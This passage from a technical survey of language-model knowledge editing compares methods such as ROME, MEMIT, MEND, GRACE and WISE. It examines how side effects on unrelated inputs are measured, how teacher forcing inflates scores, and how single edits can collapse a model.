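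$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old memories count against the new ones. The scale of $C$ cancelled out of ROME's formula, but here it matters. With a single new fact, MEMIT's formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{\lambda + k^TC^{-1}k},$$

which is ROME's update with $\lambda$ added to the denominator. The output for the edited key moves in the same direction but stops short of the target, and every side effect shrinks by the same factor. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, $k^TC^{-1}k$ was 1.25. Setting $\lambda$ to 1.25 as well would move the edited output halfway, from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, and would halve the shifts for all other keys.

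For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000. This is close to the average of $k^TC^{-1}k$ over ordinary text, which equals the number of entries in a key (16,384 in GPT-J). When they raised $\lambda$, the edited model did better on neighbouring subjects and wrote more fluently, but reliability and generalization fell. The combined score peaked when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, a gradient search finds a target hidden state at layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model give the new answer. The algorithm then edits layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap, and so on up to layer 8, where it tries to close the whole remaining gap. Before each new edit, it runs the facts through the changed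 model again to measure that gap, so later edits can make up for some of the earlier shortfall. Using more layers improved reliability, generalization and the score for neighbouring subjects. Edits to late MLP layers or to attention did considerably worse.

The main test inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, scored in the same way as the ROME experiments.

| Model and method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Neighbouring subjects (%) |
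|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME ended near 50% on every measure, the score expected from guessing at random between the true and false answers. MEND kept its score for neighbouring subjects only because its edits had almost no effect. MEMIT made nearly all the edits, but its score for neighbouring subjects fell by about ten points. On ZsRE, where the 10,000 edits were true facts, MEMIT raised reliability from 26.4% to 96.7%, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. As a realistic test, Meng and colleagues also updated GPT-J with the results of the American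 elections of November 2022. The model gave the new answer to every edited prompt and to 94% of paraphrases.

With only a few edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT and protected neighbouring subjects slightly less well, probably because of its exact constraint. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) suggests that this constraint is not why ROME fails at scale. It derives a batch method, EMMET, that imposes an exact constraint for every new fact, and finds that it performs about as well as MEMIT and degrades the model in a similar way. MEMIT's advantage over repeated ROME edits therefore seems to come mostly from solving for the facts jointly. Exact constraints can still conflict within a batch. The key depends on the subject and not on the relation, so two facts about the same person share a key but need different values. No matrix can satisfy both constraints, whereas least squares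 gives a compromise between them.

MEMIT is slow. The 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 7.4 hours, 6.5 of them spent searching for hidden states, although these searches could run in parallel. That excludes the time to collect $C$, which *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) puts at roughly 56 hours on one GPU for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights.

### MEND: a network that learns to edit

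MEND trains an editor network beforehand to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change. It took only 98 seconds to make the same 10,000 edits, but they had little effect.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* makes this affordable with a fact about gradients. For one token, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix,

$$\nabla_W L = \delta\,u^T,$$

where $u$ is the vector that enters the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the vector that comes out. For a longer text, the gradients of the tokens add up. If the matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, its gradient has 100 million entries, but $u$ and $\delta$ have only 20,000 between them. The editor takes these two vectors and returns two new ones, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

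$$W' = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^T,$$

with one term per token $t$ and a learned step size $\alpha$. Before training, the editor returns its inputs unchanged, so it starts out as ordinary fine-tuning.

For some other input $q$, the edit shifts the matrix's output by $-\alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t(\tilde u_t^T q)$. ROME controls the equivalent product by computing $C^{-1}k$ from statistics. MEND has to learn, from examples, vectors $\tilde u$ that overlap little with unrelated inputs. Each training step applies an edit with new answer $y_e$, then tests the edited model on a paraphrase $x'$ and on an unrelated input $x_{loc}$. The editor's weights change to reduce

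$$-0.1\,\log p_{\theta_e}(y_e \mid x') \;+\; D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big).$$

The first term rewards the new answer, and the second penalizes any change in the model's predictions for the unrelated input. ROME's penalty applies instead to the output of one layer.

However, the unrelated inputs are drawn at random, so they rarely resemble the edit. This may be why MEND did badly on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects in the single-edit tests. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* reports a failure of this kind, in which a small T5 model edited to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico also named him as the vice president.

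MEND handles a batch by computing a change for each fact separately and adding the changes. On BART-base, a model with 139 million weights, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. The drop in accuracy on other questions grew from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

Making the edits one after another is harder still. The editor was trained only on gradients from the original model. Once an edit has changed the weights, the same fact produces different vectors $u$ and $\delta$, and it may need a different weight change. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B, where MEND's reliability was 95% after one edit, 26% after ten and zero after a hundred. Locality fell in the same way, so the edits were ruining the model as well as failing. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) addresses this by training the editor with reinforcement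 learning over sequences of edits, so that it has to edit a model its earlier edits have already changed. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), this has reduced the problem.

### Storing edits outside the original weights

The other designs freeze the original weights, so an input that no edit is applied to gets exactly the old answer, however many edits there are. The difficulty is then deciding which inputs the edits should affect. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) concludes that a store of edits is useful only when the system correctly identifies when an edit is relevant.

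**SERAC** (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*) uses the text of a question to decide whether to pass it to a second model. It stores edits as text, and a classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each one. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second model, which is usually smaller than the original, receives the question and the best-matching edit. The order of the edits makes no difference, and a maintainer can reuse the classifier and second model with other base models. Training them requires a collection of example edits, with questions inside and outside the scope of each.

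The classifier was right about 99.6% of randomly chosen unrelated questions and 96.7% of unrelated questions that looked similar to an edit, such as one about the class of a different warship. On a fact-checking task, it was right about only 70.6% of such lookalikes. Some of those claims differ from others only in a number, for instance 105,000 coronavirus deaths instead of 111,000. The second model answered only 4.2% of the lookalike questions correctly, so a routing error usually produces a wrong answer. The classifier also missed 14.5% of the harder questions that an edit should have affected. Each stored edit takes only about three kilobytes. However, the two extra networks raised memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes for question answering, and from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes for fact-checking, where the original model was small.

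**GRACE** (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*) stores edits in a codebook attached to one layer and applies an edit based on the distance between hidden states. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made the mistake, and the value is a vector, found by gradient descent, that leads the model to the right answer. For a new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the prompt's hidden state is within that entry's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the layer runs as usual. When a new edit falls close to an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

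Edits that share answers can share entries, so 1,000 ZsRE edits to a small T5 model needed only 137 keys. Corrections to biographies, where each answer was a different sentence, needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits. The edited model ran 1.32 times slower on average and did not slow further as the codebook grew. Anyone can undo an edit by deleting its entry.

With a wider radius, a GRACE edit applies to more paraphrases but also to more unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B with GRACE and measured 93% reliability and 100% locality, but only 8% generalization. Generalization was 36% even after a single edit. They suggest that the last token's hidden state represents meaning poorly in models that generate text from left to right. Wang and colleagues developed a rival method, however, and Hartvigsen and colleagues found that edits to T5 did carry over to unseen paraphrases,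 more so with larger radii. Still, a codebook that recognises little beyond the original wording is not much better than the lookup table that Sinitsin and colleagues rejected in 2020.

**WISE** is the rival. It copies the matrix $W_{proj}$ of one layer in the middle-to-late part of the network and trains the edits into the copy, $W_{side}$. For an input with key $k$, it then computes

$$\|(W_{side} - W)\,k\|.$$

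WISE measures the size of the shift that the edits would cause at the edited layer, the same quantity that ROME is designed to keep small on ordinary text. If the shift exceeds a threshold, the layer uses the edited copy of its matrix. Otherwise it uses the original matrix, so the edits have no effect. During training, an extra loss term pushes the shift up for edited prompts and down for unrelated ones. The threshold is the smallest shift recorded for any edited prompt.

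After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE had 77% reliability, 72% generalization and 100% locality. It handled paraphrases far better than GRACE but was somewhat less reliable. Without the extra loss term, locality was 72%. The perfect locality score is less impressive because the unrelated questions came from Natural Questions and would seldom resemble an edit. The copy adds 0.64% more parameters and about 3% to the running time. A variant for longer sequences of edits keeps several copies and picks the one with the largest shift. After 3,000 edits, its average over the three measures was 73%, against 82% with perfect routing, so picking the wrong copy lowered the average by nine points.

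**SoLA** gives each edit its own adapter, a pair of thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix $W$, so the output for input $x$ becomes $Wx + BAx$. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) train an adapter for each edit, then freeze it along with a key taken from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. A new prompt activates the adapter with the nearest key if the distance is below 0.01. Otherwise the original model runs unchanged.

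Luo and colleagues froze SoLA's keys to avoid a fault in MELO, an earlier system that groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. The more often the centres moved, the more prompts got the wrong adapter, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited inputs. SoLA's final scores are only slightly better. On ZsRE, its average for making edits and retaining old answers was 0.86, against 0.85 for MELO and 0.83 for GRACE, and the tests used only small, old models. Luo and colleagues present the removal of single edits as new, although GRACE's codebook already allowed it. SoLA also uses the same kind of key as GRACE, so a paraphrase gets the old answer if its hidden state is too far from that of the original prompt.

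*More Edits, More Stable* objects to such stores in general because their memory use and running time grow with the number of edits. This objection applies to a design with one adapter per edit, but much less to WISE with a single copy, whose size is fixed. According to Salehoof and colleagues, designs that preserve the weights don't integrate new knowledge deeply, but they keep edits local and easy to reverse.

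| Family | What it changes | What it stores | How it tries to protect unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate-then-edit (ROME, MEMIT) | $W_{proj}$ in one or several MLP layers | Key covariance, collected once per model | Penalizes shifts in the layer's output on ordinary text |
| Learned editor (MEND) | MLP weights in the last few blocks | A trained editor network | Trains the editor to keep predictions on random inputs unchanged |
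| Second model (SERAC) | Nothing in the original model | Edits as text, a classifier and a second model | Sends a question to the second model only if the classifier finds a matching edit |
| Codebook (GRACE) | One layer's output, for matching inputs | A key, value and radius per entry | Acts only within a radius of a stored key |
| Side memory (WISE) | A copy of one $W_{proj}$ | The edited copy and a threshold | Uses the copy only if the edits would cause a large shift |
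| Routed adapters (SoLA) | The output of the edited layers, for matching inputs | An adapter and its keys for each edit | Acts only within a fixed distance of a stored key |

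## How is damage to unrelated inputs measured?

Locality is defined by comparing the edited model with the original model, but the usual ways of scoring it don't make that comparison. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common procedures, one for ZsRE and one for CounterFact, that both compare the edited model with an answer recorded in the dataset.

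### The two usual scores

With ZsRE, the scorer takes an unrelated question, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*, and its recorded answer, Hugo Weaving. The software feeds both to the edited model in one pass and checks the answer token by token. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left\{\operatorname{argmax}_{y}\, f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) = y_j\right\}.$$

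In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got them wrong. This makes long answers easy, because once the model is given "Massachusetts", it will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

CounterFact's score for neighbouring subjects only compares the probabilities of the true answer and the edited one, so it misses a shift to any third answer. If an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model can name Stanford as a colleague's employer and still pass, as long as Illinois remains more probable than Massachusetts.

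Liu and colleagues tested how closely these scores track what a model knows. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions and had another model judge whether its replies agreed with the recorded answers. Only about a third did. The teacher-forced score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely depended on whether the model knew the answer. On CounterFact, about half the replies agreed, and the model still passed 81.2% of the prompts where its reply disagreed.

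They then made 2,000 edits in one batch with MEMIT and varied $\lambda$, which sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. Besides the usual score, they recorded how often the edits left the model's most probable next token after an unrelated prompt unchanged.

| MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CounterFact, usual score (%) | CounterFact, same top token (%) | ZsRE, usual score (%) | ZsRE, same top token (%) |
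|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| $\lambda$ = 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| $\lambda$ = 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| $\lambda$ = 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

At the usual setting, the top token changed for more than half of the unrelated ZsRE questions, even though the usual score rose by five points. With RLEdit, which trains its editor by reinforcement learning, the ZsRE score fell only slightly, from 38.6% before editing to 36.7%, but the top token changed for more than 98% of the questions.

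A changed token is not always damage. ZsRE's new answers are short, so training on 2,000 of them may lead a model that usually answers in full sentences to begin with the name instead, which could also explain why the usual score rose. Liu and colleagues concede that the next token doesn't capture everything about a longer answer. Still, their measure ranked ten editing methods almost identically on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation for the usual scores was −0.09, so a method's place in a published locality ranking may depend heavily on the dataset.

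### Putting the edit in front of the prompt

A short prompt about a neighbouring subject also leaves out the words most likely to trigger the edit. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts". Going by ROME's formula, this may happen because the shift has its full strength at the last token of the subject, and attention can carry the result to any later point in the text.

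Their benchmark, CounterFact+, uses the same scoring rule but puts the edited statement before each neighbour prompt. For example, after an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model reads that statement and then completes a sentence about Montesquieu's native language.

| Model and method (single edits) | CounterFact neighbours (%) | CounterFact+ neighbours (%) |
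|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse with the extra sentence, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent text. Each edited model should therefore be compared with the unedited model in the same column. On GPT-J, the drop caused by a ROME edit grows from 4 points to 30, and the drop caused by a MEMIT edit grows from 1 point to 23. Limited fine-tuning causes a drop of only 9 points, but such edits failed on about half of the paraphrases in the original CounterFact tests, so it may do less damage partly because its edits are less effective.

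Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared whole output distributions. If $P(w)$ is the original model's probability for the next token $w$ and $P^*(w)$ is the edited model's, they computed the KL divergence

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)},$$

which is zero only if the two models agree on every token. This picks up changes that the two-answer comparison misses, such as a higher probability for "Vatican" after the Louvre edit. Both models read the same prompt, so the measure doesn't blame the edit for confusion that the extra sentence causes by itself. On GPT-J, adding the sentence raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning.

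The damage measured for a method can depend heavily on which unrelated inputs researchers choose. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) collects results for GPT-J on several kinds. SERAC, which routes questions to a second model, scored 99.5% on other attributes of the edited subject but 39.2% when an edited statement came before an unrelated question, presumably because the edit's own words led its classifier to treat the question as in scope. ROME scored 78.9% and 50.4% on the same two tests. When a fact has several right answers, an edit can also strengthen one at the expense of the others, which none of these tests would detect. In a test of this, models edited with ROME neglected more than half of the right answers in 78% of cases, and models edited with MEMIT did so in 70%.

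### When the model has to answer by itself

Teacher forcing also inflates reliability. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering collections. Yang, Sun and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, one at a time, and then had it answer without teacher forcing. Averaged across six editing methods, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%. ROME reached 59% and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61%, but GRACE reached only 1%.

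Across three models, switching to free answers cut average reliability from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop. Using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues traced the loss to four differences in procedure. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Reliability (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
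|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| A short instruction comes before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A judge model replaces token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 8 points, and letting the model finish its own answer lowers it by another 23. The usual procedure cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any errors after that point. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly but kept repeating the name. The judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as wrong, so part of the drop comes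 from models that took up the fact but failed to stop. A user would still see a faulty answer, but 38.5% probably understates how often the edit itself succeeded.

Locality after single edits remained high when models answered freely. On QAEdit, ROME kept 92% to 96% of unrelated answers intact, depending on the model, and MEMIT kept 88% to 94%. The choice of procedure mattered far more after 1,000 edits in a row. WISE's locality on Llama-3-8B was 74% with teacher forcing, the usual procedure, and 10% with free answers, so teacher forcing can hide damage to unrelated inputs as well as failed edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) takes up this criticism by treating free generation as a core measure, and reports that methods which change the weights aggressively often do well under teacher forcing and badly without it.

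### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

An edit can also make the model give the new answer to a prompt that contains the edited subject but has a different correct answer. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, "English" is the wrong way to finish a sentence about what her mother tongue is *not*. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. Each method made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, on four datasets and two models. The paper also tested the reverse, by editing in a negated statement ("is not English") and then asking the plain question. The figures below, for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are the percentage of prompts to which the model replied with the edit's target word.

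| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE (made for multi-step questions) | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterFact (another set of false facts) | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

A perfect edit would score near zero in the last two columns. The other eight methods gave similar results, and the paper concludes that edits act as shortcuts from the subject to the target word and depend little on the words in between. It compares edits to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise changes an image's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Both procedures look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and neither is optimized to avoid that output where it would be wrong.

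The design of ROME and MEMIT fits this explanation well. They write the new value at the subject's last token, and a language model processes text from left to right. When it processes "Darrieux", it hasn't yet reached "is" or "is not", so the edit adds the same value in both cases. Only later parts of the network could respond to the "not", and the edit leaves those unchanged.

The paper's claim that every method collapses on all four datasets is too strong, though. On WikiCounterFact, Llama edited with the nine methods gave the target word for only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, although fewer of the edits worked there in the first place. A full test would also need to measure how often an unedited model ignores "not" for facts it learned in training, because editing may not have caused some of the failures.

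The second test turned each edit into a statement and asked the model whether the statement was true. It left out statements that the model had accepted both before and after the edit. After MEMIT edits, Llama accepted 65% of the remaining CounterFact statements and 33% of those from MQuAKE. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 37% and 15%. These rates are much lower than the reliability scores, but the Llama results show that many edits carry over to a question whose answer never mentions the target word.

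### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether an edited model prefers its new answer when the old one is also offered. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 correct facts from ZsRE, then gave it multiple-choice questions listing its old answer and the new one, with "uncertain" as a third option in some runs. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where the model gives the new answer when generating freely but doesn't choose it from the options. They tested UltraEdit, which needs no trained editor, as well as AlphaEdit and RLEdit.

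| | Writes the new answer (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) | Chooses it after reading support for the old answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model write the new answer far more often but hardly changed its multiple-choice answers. Rewording the multiple-choice prompt moved the unedited model's results by 1 to 3 points, so UltraEdit's gain of under 4 points may be mostly noise. AlphaEdit passed the multiple-choice test, but its edits failed almost completely when the prompt contained a passage supporting the old answer. The unedited model also tends to follow such passages, so the failure may partly be an ordinary response to context.

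Further edits to the same facts worked less well. Gu and colleagues replaced the new answers with false ones and then restored the correct ones. After the third round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first. The model edited with RLEdit chose it 27.8% of the time, less often than the unedited model.

AlphaEdit succeeded, but it also disturbed unrelated inputs the most. For unrelated questions, the log-probability of the model's original answer changed by 6.3 on average, which is a factor of more than 500 in probability if the logarithms are natural. The change was 4.7 for RLEdit and 2.5 for UltraEdit. Yet when a judge model marked the AlphaEdit model's free-form answers to unrelated questions, accuracy had fallen only from 44.4% to 42.1%. How much this side effect matters depends on whether the user needs the probabilities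 or only the answers.

Gu and colleagues interpret surface compliance as a sign that the edit didn't change the model's underlying memory. Their experiment shows only that two ways of asking the same question get different answers. It covers one dataset and models of at most eight billion weights.

### What would support a claim of "no side effects"?

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
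|---|---|---|
| Locality on randomly chosen questions | Large changes in short answers | Errors close to the edited fact, and shifts in probability |
| Neighbouring subjects, with the edited statement in front | Leaks into related facts and later text | Loss of skills such as arithmetic |
| Comparison of next-token distributions | Shifts that leave the answer unchanged | Whether a shift does harm, and errors later in the answer |
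| Perplexity on ordinary text | Collapse, at little cost | Damage to a few facts or a single skill |
| General benchmarks | Loss of broad skills | Changes to individual facts |
| Free generation | Repetition and added errors | Anything outside the sampled prompts |
| Negated, true-or-false and multiple-choice questions | Edits that fire regardless of meaning, or hold in only one format | The edit's own share of the errors, unless the original model takes the same test |

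A fair claim that editing has not harmed performance on unrelated inputs would need most of these tests, run on the original and edited models with the same prompts. At a minimum, the tests should cover neighbouring subjects (with and without the edited statement in front), negated prompts, and general benchmarks. They should use free generation wherever the task calls for written answers. Perplexity can give an early warning of damage, but a normal value rules out very little. A maintainer whose software uses the model's probabilities would also need to compare the two models' output distributions. The number of edits tested should match the intended use.

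Evaluations have to report reliability alongside all of these scores, and measure it by free generation too, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GRACE still had 100% locality on QAEdit after 1,000 sequential edits, but the models gave the new answer to only about 2% of the edited questions.

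## Can a single edit break a model?

A single ROME edit can destroy a language model's ability to produce coherent text. Two research groups discovered this independently in early 2024, and both traced it to a mistake in ROME's published code. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found it while making long sequences of edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The models slowly got worse, then failed completely after one particular edit. To test whether the earlier edits had caused the failure, they made that edit first on a fresh copy of the model, and it broke that copy too. They called such edits "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal one.

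### One edit in 260

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched systematically for single edits that break a model. They used ROME to make each edit in CounterFact on a fresh copy of the model, and counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity rose above 1,000. This happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama-2 7B.

Even for GPT-J, only 0.4% of the records, or about one in 260, break the model with a single edit, so they barely affect average scores. But a maintainer who kept adding random edits from CounterFact would probably hit one within a few hundred. This fits the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose models broke down after 100 to 1,000 edits.

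For each model, Yang and colleagues then took the edited copy with the highest perplexity and tested it on three tasks. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two answers makes physical sense. In HellaSwag, it chooses the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word.

| Model | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | – |
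| GPT-2 XL, original | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 68 |
| GPT-2 XL, after one edit | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J, original | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 | 50 |
| GPT-J, after one edit | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 184,391 |
| Llama-2 7B, original | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 37 |
| Llama-2 7B, after one edit | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 7,751 |

After the edits, all three models did no better than guessing. The edits look harmless. One changed the creator of *Minecraft* from Microsoft to IBM, and another changed Spain's location to Antarctica. GPT-J also broke after a ROME edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, which is true, so the falsehood of the other statements was not the problem.

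### Perplexity as an alarm

Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a cheap substitute. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 179,838 is worse than giving every token the same probability. To measure perplexity, Yang and colleagues collected 10,000 English sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, news and books, with smaller sets of 1,000 and 50 sentences for quick checks.

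They tested perplexity as a substitute for benchmark tests by deliberately damaging each model to 23 different degrees, from close to its original perplexity up to about 50,000, and running each damaged copy on the benchmark tasks. The cause of the damage didn't matter. One copy of Llama-2 reached a perplexity of 9,613 after a single ROME edit, and another reached 97 after 18 rounds of constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task, and the rank correlations were all statistically significant. The correlations were weaker on two question-answering tasks, where scores had already reached their minimum at moderate perplexities.

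The perplexity threshold of 1,000 detects ruined models, but a model can lose a skill long before reaching it. In a later experiment by Yang and colleagues, a Llama-2 model with a perplexity of only 100 answered 1.2% of Natural Questions correctly, down from 18.6%. A maintainer would do better to watch for any clear rise above the original model's perplexity. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for spotting drastic changes, not for fine comparisons between models.

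Locality, the usual measure of side effects, can miss a model's collapse. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score of 1, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on PIQA, close to chance. Another edit, moving Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, gave a locality score of 0, but the model's perplexity was normal and the edit left its PIQA score unchanged. A locality score for a single edit depends on a small sample of short completions, so it can easily be wrong in either direction.

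### Hard and ordinary edits in sequence

The collapses involved only 107 different records because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J mostly failed on the same ones. Yang and colleagues made these 107 "hard" edits one after another on a single copy of a model, then made 107 ordinary edits from the rest of CounterFact on a fresh copy in the same way. On Llama-2 7B, the results differed considerably between editing methods.

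| Llama-2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| **107 ordinary edits** | | | | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| **107 hard edits** | | | | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,120 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
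| MEND | 40,700 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 119 billion | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 68,500 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

ROME did best on ordinary edits, losing about one point on each task. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model on ordinary and hard edits alike, so the hard cases don't explain their failure. MEMIT's ordinary edits caused a near-total loss on Natural Questions, so Yang and colleagues are generous in saying that it, like ROME, preserved the model's abilities on those edits.

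On the hard edits, nearly every combination of method and model led to collapse within 60 edits. In one of the two exceptions, MEMIT left GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits took effect. In the other, constrained fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 269, which is serious damage but not collapse. ROME's failure on this set was expected, because an edit counted as hard only if making it alone with ROME had already broken one of the models. MEMIT's failure is more informative, because Gupta and colleagues found that the edit that disabled a model late in a MEMIT sequence did not disable it when they made that edit first.

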